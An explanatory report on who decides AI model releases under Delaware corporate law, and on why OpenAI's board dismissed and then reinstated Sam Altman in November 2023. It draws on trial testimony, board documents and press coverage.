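# Board and executive disputes over the release of AI systems, and how the press reports them

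## Who decides when an AI system is released?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train artificial intelligence (AI) systems and then decide whether, when and in what form to deploy them, which means making them available to users outside the team that built them. Several of these companies have boards, trusts or committees whose job includes checking how quickly executives release systems, and some of those bodies have publicly fallen out with the executives. In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days.

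The board of directors nearly always has final legal authority over a release, but in practice executives decide, and the directors only sometimes hear about it beforehand.

### What boards, executives and investors can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, like most large American corporations, so Delaware law determines the powers of their boards and executives. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board either manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. Almost all boards choose to direct. They appoint a chief executive, approve the budget and the long-term plan, and leave other decisions, including product launches, to the executives. A board can take back any of those decisions, for example by voting on every release, and it can replace a chief executive in whom it has lost confidence. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language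 guide from the State of Delaware, counts hiring and firing executives among a board's ordinary business decisions.

Shareholders choose the directors, and holders of a majority of the shares can, with some exceptions, remove a director at any time without giving a reason. But shareholders cannot order the company to launch a product or hold one back. Investors in start-ups are usually more involved in decisions. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the usual arrangement, in which venture capital firms buy preferred shares that often come with board seats and a veto over certain major actions. Through those seats, they take part in hiring and firing senior managers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on OpenAI's board.

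An advisory board, unlike a board of directors, gives a company advice but has no legal power over whether the company follows it. OpenAI's first bylaws, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) as a California charity, limit advisory committees to making recommendations and carrying out what the board of directors decides.

### What fiduciary duty requires

Directors must use these powers in line with their fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and the purpose it serves. Care requires them to find out the relevant facts before deciding, and loyalty requires them to put the organisation ahead of themselves. Loyalty typically requires a board free of conflicts of interest, according to Foley (2024), a law firm that wrote about the OpenAI case.

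The purpose depends on the company's legal form, as a delayed release shows. Suppose a new model has produced worrying test results, and fixing the problem would take three months and cost a lot of revenue.

In an ordinary company, the directors serve the corporation and its shareholders. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a note from the law firm Cooley, explains that directors may weigh harm to outsiders only so far as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests. They could still delay a release, because harmful products bring lawsuits, scrutiny from regulators and lost customers. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges do not second-guess a decision that careful directors without a conflict of interest made in good faith, even if it turns out badly. The rule would protect a decision to launch on time as well as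 a decision to delay.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that its directors owe their duties to the organisation in light of its charitable purposes. If the purpose is safe AI, revenue lost by holding back a release matters only to the extent that the money would have served that purpose. *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the California Attorney General's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, states that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it exists to benefit.

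A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

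The duty to balance is weaker than it sounds. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom the company promises to benefit. To sue over the balance, shareholders must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Fan and Nguyen note that the statute gives the public benefit no particular weight, so the board decides how much it counts.

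Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled in July 2026 on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe shareholders in a change of control. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Its board accepted a rescue that would let two lenders raise their stake from about 25 to about 85 per cent at $2.25 a share. The shares had been valued at $15.50 in 2021. Other shareholders sued, arguing that a committee of directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. When an ordinary company sells control, judges ask whether the directors followed a reasonable process for getting the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this test does not fit directors who must balance three interests. Cooley reports that he dismissed the case because the plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price and did not allege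 that the directors had ignored the other two interests.

The reasoning in the case also applies to AI releases, although the case did not involve AI. Directors of a public benefit corporation have broad and roughly equal discretion to delay a launch for safety reasons or to go ahead with it.

### From training to launch

The route to a release varies between companies and keeps changing. In outline, a large model goes through these steps:

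1. **Training.** Executives choose the model's size, its data and how much computing power to spend on it. The board may have approved the budget, and that can be its last formal vote on the system.
2. **Testing.** Staff, often with outside testers, measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave. They might check whether it helps a user plan a cyberattack, or how easily someone can talk it past its safeguards.
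3. **Safety review.** A smaller group compares the results with the company's rules. Many large developers publish those rules as a frontier safety framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint safety board that reviewed deployments.
4. **Executive decision.** The chief executive or a deputy weighs the review against rivals' launches, customers' demands and the available computing power, and picks a date.
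5. **Launch.** This often happens in stages, with a small group of users first. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it later. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get them back.
6. **Report to the board.** Directors receive a briefing or a paper, before the launch or after it.

Directors depend on executives for information at nearly every step. The people who run the tests work for the chief executive. A director who reads that a model passed its safety review has to trust that the staff ran the right tests, that they left nothing important out of the summary, and that the reviewers had time to finish before the launch date promised to customers.

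The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, though the State of Delaware guide adds that they should read such reports critically. A director who approves a launch in good faith because of a misleading report will probably not have to pay damages, but the model will still have been released.

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave every director the right to examine the corporation's books and records for purposes related to the job. That right helps a director who already suspects a problem. But the bylaws required only one board meeting a year, and directors who met that rarely would have few chances to become suspicious.

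The board keeps formal authority, the legal right to decide, but real authority, effective control over what happens, tends to go to whoever holds the test results and sets the date. OpenAI has since tried to give its board more real authority. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*, published the month after Altman's dismissal, described a plan for the company's Preparedness team to send the board monthly documentation. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a committee of the nonprofit's board now has explicit power to halt a release.

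### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. Its directors later concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for the work, and in 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit business under the nonprofit.

By November 2023, OpenAI had several layers, with the nonprofit's board at the top. The nonprofit controlled everything below it through a small management company it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC. Investors and employees held their stakes in a middle layer, which owned most of the company at the bottom. Microsoft had a minority stake in that bottom company, 49 per cent according to Aprill and colleagues.

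The for-profit business was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit agreed in advance and any excess went to the nonprofit. When OpenAI set it up, only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the business at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

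OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed one of its related companies. It opens with a notice warning investors that the duties to the mission and to OpenAI's charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and that the company might never make a profit.

Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, a significant part of it as cloud computing rather than cash, but had no vote on the board. It got a non-voting observer only after the board had reinstated Altman. The directors also had a say over how long Microsoft's rights would last, because its licence did not cover artificial general intelligence and, as Fan and Nguyen note, the board would determine when OpenAI had reached that point. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable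 work.

Six people held these powers in November 2023. Three were co-founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group.

After the dismissal, The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* still cited the bylaws of January 2016. These bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members and gave members the sole right to elect and remove directors. A majority could remove a colleague at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. To dismiss an officer such as the chief executive, the board had to hold a meeting with at least 48 hours'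 notice or obtain every director's written consent. Four of six directors could therefore quickly remove the other two and then, as the whole remaining board, dismiss an officer by written consent.

OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. In an ordinary company, shareholders who disliked what the four directors did could have voted them out. The clause did not favour the cautious side, since four directors loyal to the chief executive could have used it to remove a critic just as quietly.

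Legal scholars disagree about how well OpenAI's governance structure was designed. Aprill and colleagues think OpenAI took unusual care to put its charitable purposes first, but warn that the structure achieves nothing unless directors fulfil their duties. Fan and Nguyen are more critical, faulting the board for lacking strong means to check a dominant chief executive. Their criticism is hard to accept as a reading of the bylaws, because a board can hardly have a stronger check than the power to dismiss him overnight. It is more convincing as a point about power in practice, which employees and investors can give an executive whatever the bylaws provide.

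### Four disputes that look alike

News reports about a quarrel at an AI company often merge four different disputes.

A dispute over pace is about whether to release a particular system now, later or never. To show that one took place, a reporter needs to identify someone who asked for a delay and the system it would have held up. A dispute over candour is about what executives told the directors, and it can arise even when every director would have approved the release. Disputes over control are about who appoints and removes whom. They need not involve safety, though both sides may have reasons to claim that they do. Executives and staff also clash over research priorities, money or safety, or because they mistrust each other. Employees have no vote in any of these disputes, but they can complain to directors, talk to reporters or resign.

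Accounts of why OpenAI's board removed Altman diverged almost at once. The board's announcement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it. The Economist called the directors' reasons murky and suggested that they may have objected to the pursuit of new products with too little concern for safety. Toner then denied that the board had acted to slow OpenAI's work, and said that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company.

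Aprill and colleagues connect the two complaints. They argue that directors cannot judge whether an executive is serving the charitable purpose, which includes balancing growth and safety, if they cannot find out what he is doing. This seems right as an account of the directors' duties, but evidence of poor candour does not show that anyone tried to stop a release.

Readers' idea of what a dispute was about depends partly on the news report's frame, which is its choice of what to present as the problem, who caused it and what matters about it. For example, the headline of Confino (2023), *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, presents the board's freedom to act alone as the problem and leaves out the board's complaint about candour.

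## Why did OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman in 2023?

The directors who dismissed Altman say they had stopped trusting what he told them, and the sworn evidence mostly supports that account. Much less evidence supports the popular idea that they were trying to slow down a product. Safety was still involved, because in several of the cases where they thought he had misled someone, the subject was a safety review.

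### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the sworn evidence about the dismissal comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI about $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose by steering it towards profit. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI replied that Musk had accepted the for-profit plan all along and sued only after his own bid to run the company had failed.

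Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they spent a lot of time on the events of November 2023. They questioned Sutskever in a deposition (testimony under oath outside court) on 1 October 2025, and he testified again at the trial in May 2026. The jury also watched recorded depositions of Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. Altman testified on 12 May.

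This testimony deserves more weight than an interview because lying under oath is a crime and lawyers for the other side can question the witnesses. But several of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies. Sutskever also still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left in 2024, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. If anything, that gave him a reason to be less critical of the company.

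The trial exhibits include text messages, a list of complaints from 2022 and Sutskever's memo to the directors, all written before or during the crisis. These documents are good evidence of what people thought at the time, though the people who wrote them could repeat mistakes as easily as witnesses can. Public statements by named people, such as Toner's May 2024 podcast interview, are the next best evidence.

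Reports from unnamed sources are the weakest evidence, but some have since been corroborated. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that complaints about abusive behaviour by Altman had strongly influenced the board. Toner later said on the record that two executives had described "psychological abuse" to the directors.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit did not settle why the board had dismissed Altman or whether he had lied to anyone. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had run out. The jurors therefore did not have to decide those questions, and their finding also left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The verdict was advisory, according to Quartz, and the decision on liability belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

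### The directors' reasons

On 16 November 2023 four of the six directors (Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever) signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. In the announcement the next day they complained that he had not been candid, but gave no examples. Two days later the board added that his "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company.

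The directors' testimony is longer but similar. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner spoke of a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause". Her list of what made up the pattern, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, covered Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and what two of his senior managers had told the board about how he ran the company.

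McCauley had "buckets of concerns" that were much the same, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that followed the trial. She also blamed Altman's behaviour for repeated crises. She testified that the nonprofit's directors had to oversee the business beneath them but did not trust the information they were getting enough to make informed decisions.

Neither woman's reported reasons include Q*, the research project that some early news stories linked to the dismissal. Their 2026 account also matches what the board announced in 2023 and what Toner said in 2024. This consistency is some evidence that the account is accurate, although colleagues who went through a difficult week together can also come to share one version of it.

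Two of the complaints had nothing to do with safety. Altman legally controlled OpenAI's fund for investing in start-ups, and the directors said that he had not been open with them about his interest in it. Field and Lopatto list this as the primary reason for the removal in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's running notes on the trial. Their summary does not fit well with Toner's own statement that there was "no one single cause".

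Altman answered this complaint by testifying that he had never received any money from the fund. He also testified that he had held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. His testimony addresses the suspicion that he was profiting from the fund, but it does not explain why the directors had not known about his position, which they needed to know to apply OpenAI's voting rule on conflicts of interest.

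Tech Brew reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested during cross-examination that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman accepted that he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. His lawyers later called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

The other complaint concerned a paper Toner published in October 2023 that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic. According to the directors, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley denied saying this. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported Toner's removal. Altman therefore had a reasonable grievance, but if McCauley is right, he pursued it by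 attributing to her an opinion she hadn't expressed.

Altman answered the general charge of dishonesty in general terms. He told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they refused to elaborate. Lopatto and Field report elsewhere in The Verge's notes that he also said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. None of these reports of his testimony includes a specific reply on the safety incidents.

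### Sutskever's memo

According to Toner, the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever answered with a long memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He told Musk's lawyers that he had thought dismissing Altman was the right response. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

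Reports differ on the memo's length. In the deposition, Molo described the exhibit as 52 pages and Sutskever agreed. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photographs. Both figures are probably right. The 52 pages are the memo about Altman, and the larger figure probably includes other material, possibly the memo about Brockman. Confirming that would require a page count for the Brockman memo.

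How much the memo proves depends heavily on Murati's reliability. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from her, as did some of the claims. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

He also named people in the memo whom the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of nobody who had followed up with them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati. He told the lawyer he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

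This weakens the memo as an independent source. A director who heard the same story from Sutskever and Murati might have thought two executives had confirmed it, when often only one had seen anything. The story could still be true. The screenshots recorded what people had actually written, and Murati later repeated some of the main complaints under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

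Murati's complaints predated the crisis. In a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman himself, she wrote that constant panic around projects was causing chaos, and that the company kept changing priorities and moving people around. She also wrote that OpenAI's top goal was to bring in $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how it got there. She proposed that Altman come to her directly when he was worried about something and use official channels when he wanted a change. In her deposition, she described her concerns as "completely management related".

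Some of what Sutskever called lying also looks more like avoiding a decision. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting this. Murati testified that Altman told people what they wanted to hear. Such behavior makes an executive hard to work for and supervise, but it is a different fault from telling a colleague that a safety check is unnecessary when nobody has said so.

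### The safety incidents

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft, was new and its methods were rough. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test whether a model was safe, and that the safety board's work became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its directors in advance. Two accounts differ slightly on how Toner found out, but in both, she did not hear it from Altman. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner testified she found out from screenshots on Twitter. In Slashdot's version, she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew.

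Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, said that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis has children with Musk, and his lawyers called her as a witness, so her account might be weak evidence on its own. But it supports what Toner and McCauley said, and she sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal.

The facts of this incident are therefore fairly secure, but people disagree about what they mean. Boards usually leave product launches to executives. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and built it on a family of models that outside developers could already use. An executive could honestly have thought the launch was too minor to bring to the board.

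Toner said she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors do their job. In the reported testimony, neither she nor Zilis claimed that the board would have stopped the launch.

**The GPT-4 enhancements.** The most detailed account of this incident is Keach Hagey's March 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal. Hagey reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Toner's own public account, from 2024, is less specific. She said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

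Of the safety incidents, this one has the weakest evidence, but it is the most serious if Hagey's account is right, because Altman would have given the board itself a false assurance about a safety approval.

Sutskever's deposition allows a rough check on the article, because OpenAI's lawyer read him two sentences from it. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board willing to replace Altman. He denied that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Hagey's reporting was therefore accurate about events but less accurate about what someone was thinking. The complaint about the enhancements depends on exactly what Altman said in a meeting, and a misunderstanding about which features had approval would be easy to mistake for a lie.

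Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India, as a test, before the joint safety board evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Of the four incidents, it is the clearest case of a model reaching users without the required review.

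However, it was Microsoft that skipped the review, and the complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it. Hagey reported that the independent directors learned of the breach when an employee told one of them, who was leaving a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she cared about the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have reliable safety processes in place before the technology became more powerful.

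Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the joint safety board. Sutskever's deposition identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in the month of the dismissal. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth. She answered "No", according to Lenz, a fact-checking site that quotes Reuters. She had compared Altman's account with that of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and lawyer, and found that they "were not the same thing".

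At the trial, Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk was paying, about OpenAI releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Assuming Molo's facts were true, Schizer replied that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Readers of the trial coverage could easily mistake that assumption for an established fact.

The evidence for those facts is poor. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the joint safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. AI Directory, a site that summarises AI news, reports that Murati made sure the model went through the board. If so, the review took place even though Altman had either tried to avoid it or misunderstood what Kwon had told him.

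Some reports also conflate this incident with the one in India. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a republished Business Insider article, says McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". In the other accounts, Microsoft's test in India involved an earlier version of GPT-4, and the disputed legal advice concerned GPT-4 Turbo.

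### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's reinstatement, two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but in a hurry and without hearing Altman's side.

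People on both sides of the dispute have since confirmed the criticism of the process. Toner testified that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side, and that the directors had not looked at the two men's personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati, whose complaints had done much to start the dispute, said the board had not followed a process people could trust.

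The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal leaves open whether he misled the directors and whether they were right to dismiss him. A board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons that do not oblige it to, such as loss of trust.

The lawyers' reasoning might have answered those questions, but OpenAI never published it. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the firm produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman told the magazine that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed that. Zilis testified that the failure to tell the public what had happened worried her "more ... than anything else". Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

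Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's summary, which came from a new board that had good reason to want the matter closed. The summary's denial that the directors acted to slow OpenAI down is somewhat more credible because Toner, who had no interest in making the new board look good, denies it too.

### Pace, candour or control?

There is little sign of a dispute over pace. In their reported testimony, the directors did not identify any product they had tried to hold back. Emmett Shear, the outsider the board appointed as chief executive during the crisis, looked into the question at the time and wrote publicly that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have taken the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models. Shear was new and relied on what the directors told him, but they had little reason to hide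 a safety motive from their own appointee.

Worries about safety seem to have raised the stakes. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). This is her description of their views, written under strain, but it fits with what others said later. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes Sutskever's view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", and McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The directors could have been content with every product OpenAI had released but not wanted Altman in charge of future ones.

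There was also a struggle for control of the board. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and Zilis, left in 2023, and that autumn Altman was discussing whether Toner should leave too. The board then had six members, so the four who dismissed him were the smallest possible majority. If Altman had replaced Toner with a supporter, the other three would have been one vote short of a majority.

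Sutskever may also have had a personal grievance. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and Sutskever's memo complained that Altman had undermined him. McCauley recalled hearing that Altman and Brockman were telling employees about "an evil coup".

This explains the timing well, but it explains less about why the independent directors wanted Altman gone. None of the three took an executive job when he left, and they gave his position first to Murati and then to Shear. If their testimony about ChatGPT is right, they had also become worried about his honesty before they had the votes to act on it.

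Altman's lack of candour with the board is the best-supported explanation for his dismissal. The directors gave this reason on the first day and have kept to it since, and the review that the new board commissioned reached much the same conclusion. The evidence for individual episodes is more uneven. Altman is accused of failing to give the directors information about ChatGPT, the India test and the start-up fund, and of telling them something false about the GPT-4 enhancements. The detail of the GPT-4 accusation comes from a newspaper.

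The strongest allegations against Altman concern the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo and McCauley's supposed opinion of Toner. In both cases, a witness testified under oath about a conversation or opinion she knew first-hand. Each time, Altman allegedly told one colleague what another thought, and the other colleague gave a different account. A misunderstanding could explain either episode. Two misunderstandings are harder to believe, though two episodes are still few compared with years of daily conversations.

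The directors could have asked Altman about both episodes before they voted. Kwon and McCauley were available to say what they had told him, and a few hours of questions might have shown whether he had lied or been careless. Sutskever feared that Altman would use any warning to stop the process, and he may well have been right. But the directors dismissed Altman without hearing an explanation.

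## Why was the dismissal reversed within five days?

The directors still had the legal power to keep Altman out when they agreed to take him back. They reinstated him because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. If the employees had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

### From Friday to Tuesday night

At about noon in California on Friday 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They also removed Brockman from the board, then announced both decisions and named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, left too. At a staff meeting Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

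The remaining executives soon turned against the board. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise quit.

On Saturday several investors, including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, worked to bring Altman back. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but had let a deadline pass. The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend.

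Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. Bloomberg reported that a return depended on the board clearing Altman of wrongdoing. The talks failed. That night the directors replaced Murati, who had been planning to rehire both men, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research subsidiary, and would also hire any colleagues who wanted to join them.

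On Monday a letter to the board circulated among the staff. The signatories wrote that they might resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary, and would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms. They wanted the board to appoint two new independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman, after which all the existing directors would resign. Sutskever, also a director, signed the letter. According to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, the other directors were still prepared to find out whether the staff would really leave.

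The directors soon gave in, and late on Tuesday night in California (already 22 November on the East Coast), OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Taylor became chair of an interim board with Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors behind the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

News reports gave very different numbers of signatures, mainly because people kept signing all day. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 at a company of more than 700 people. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 out of roughly 770, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700. The Financial Times counted 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday, while other reports gave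 a final figure of 745. Either figure is about 97 per cent. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but a few false names would hardly change the percentage.

### Why legal authority was not enough

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a principal and an agent choose between projects, and neither knows at first which are good. A board and its managers are one of their examples.

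The board learns enough to judge the projects for itself with probability *E*, and the managers with probability *e*. If the board learns enough, it picks the project it likes best. If only the managers do, they propose their favourite and the board approves it, because choosing blindly could be worse. The managers therefore have real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. With invented figures of 20 per cent for *E* and 90 per cent for *e*, the managers effectively make 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the decisions.

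The board's expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of informing itself. *B* is the board's gain from its own favourite project, and *α* is the fraction of *B* it can expect from the managers' favourite. An uninformed board loses little when *α* is close to 1, because both sides want much the same thing, but it loses a lot when *α* is low.

The directors' complaint about candour fits this model well. They depended on Altman for information, so he could keep *E* low, and they had come to doubt that he shared their goals. By 17 November they thought they knew enough to overrule him. In the basic model their decision would have stood, because an informed principal can always overrule the agent.

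But in the basic model, the subordinate cannot quit. Aghion and Tirole leave out that option because they assume that the superior's decision never makes the subordinate worse off, on average, than doing nothing. They add that quitting becomes relevant once the superior's favourite project can seriously harm the subordinate. Many employees thought Altman's dismissal would harm them that much. The directors then had to consider what their decision would be worth after the staff had gone, which they could not learn from any information about Altman.

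Aghion and Tirole also cite the economist Herbert Simon's older idea that workers obey a boss only within an "area of acceptance". OpenAI's employees had probably never had to think about the limits of theirs before the dismissal.

### What each side could withhold

The employees could quit, and they had other jobs to go to. Microsoft had offered to hire them, and Salesforce's chief executive publicly promised to match OpenAI researchers' pay. One investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Anthropic and another AI company, Cohere, also received more enquiries than usual from OpenAI's customers.

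Microsoft could withhold computing power and money. It had pledged up to $13 billion, and Piedmont Exedra reports Nadella's testimony that it also supplied custom-built supercomputers and cloud services. He does not seem to have publicly threatened to withhold either, and he told customers their services would continue. The job offer was a more effective threat. Microsoft already had a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI's researchers could probably have continued much of their work at Microsoft.

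Nadella had his own reasons for acting quickly. He testified that he feared employees would leave en masse and that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reports. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft finished the legal work for the new subsidiary within 24 hours. In interviews on the Monday, Nadella said he would back Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft, and either outcome suited Microsoft better than having Altman as a competitor.

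OpenAI's other investors, who had no vote on the board, had less power. Some were exploring a lawsuit, and one person at a venture fund said it could come the next day but didn't say what the legal claim would be. Their money mattered more than the threat of a lawsuit. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and The Information reported that the dismissal had put the sale at risk.

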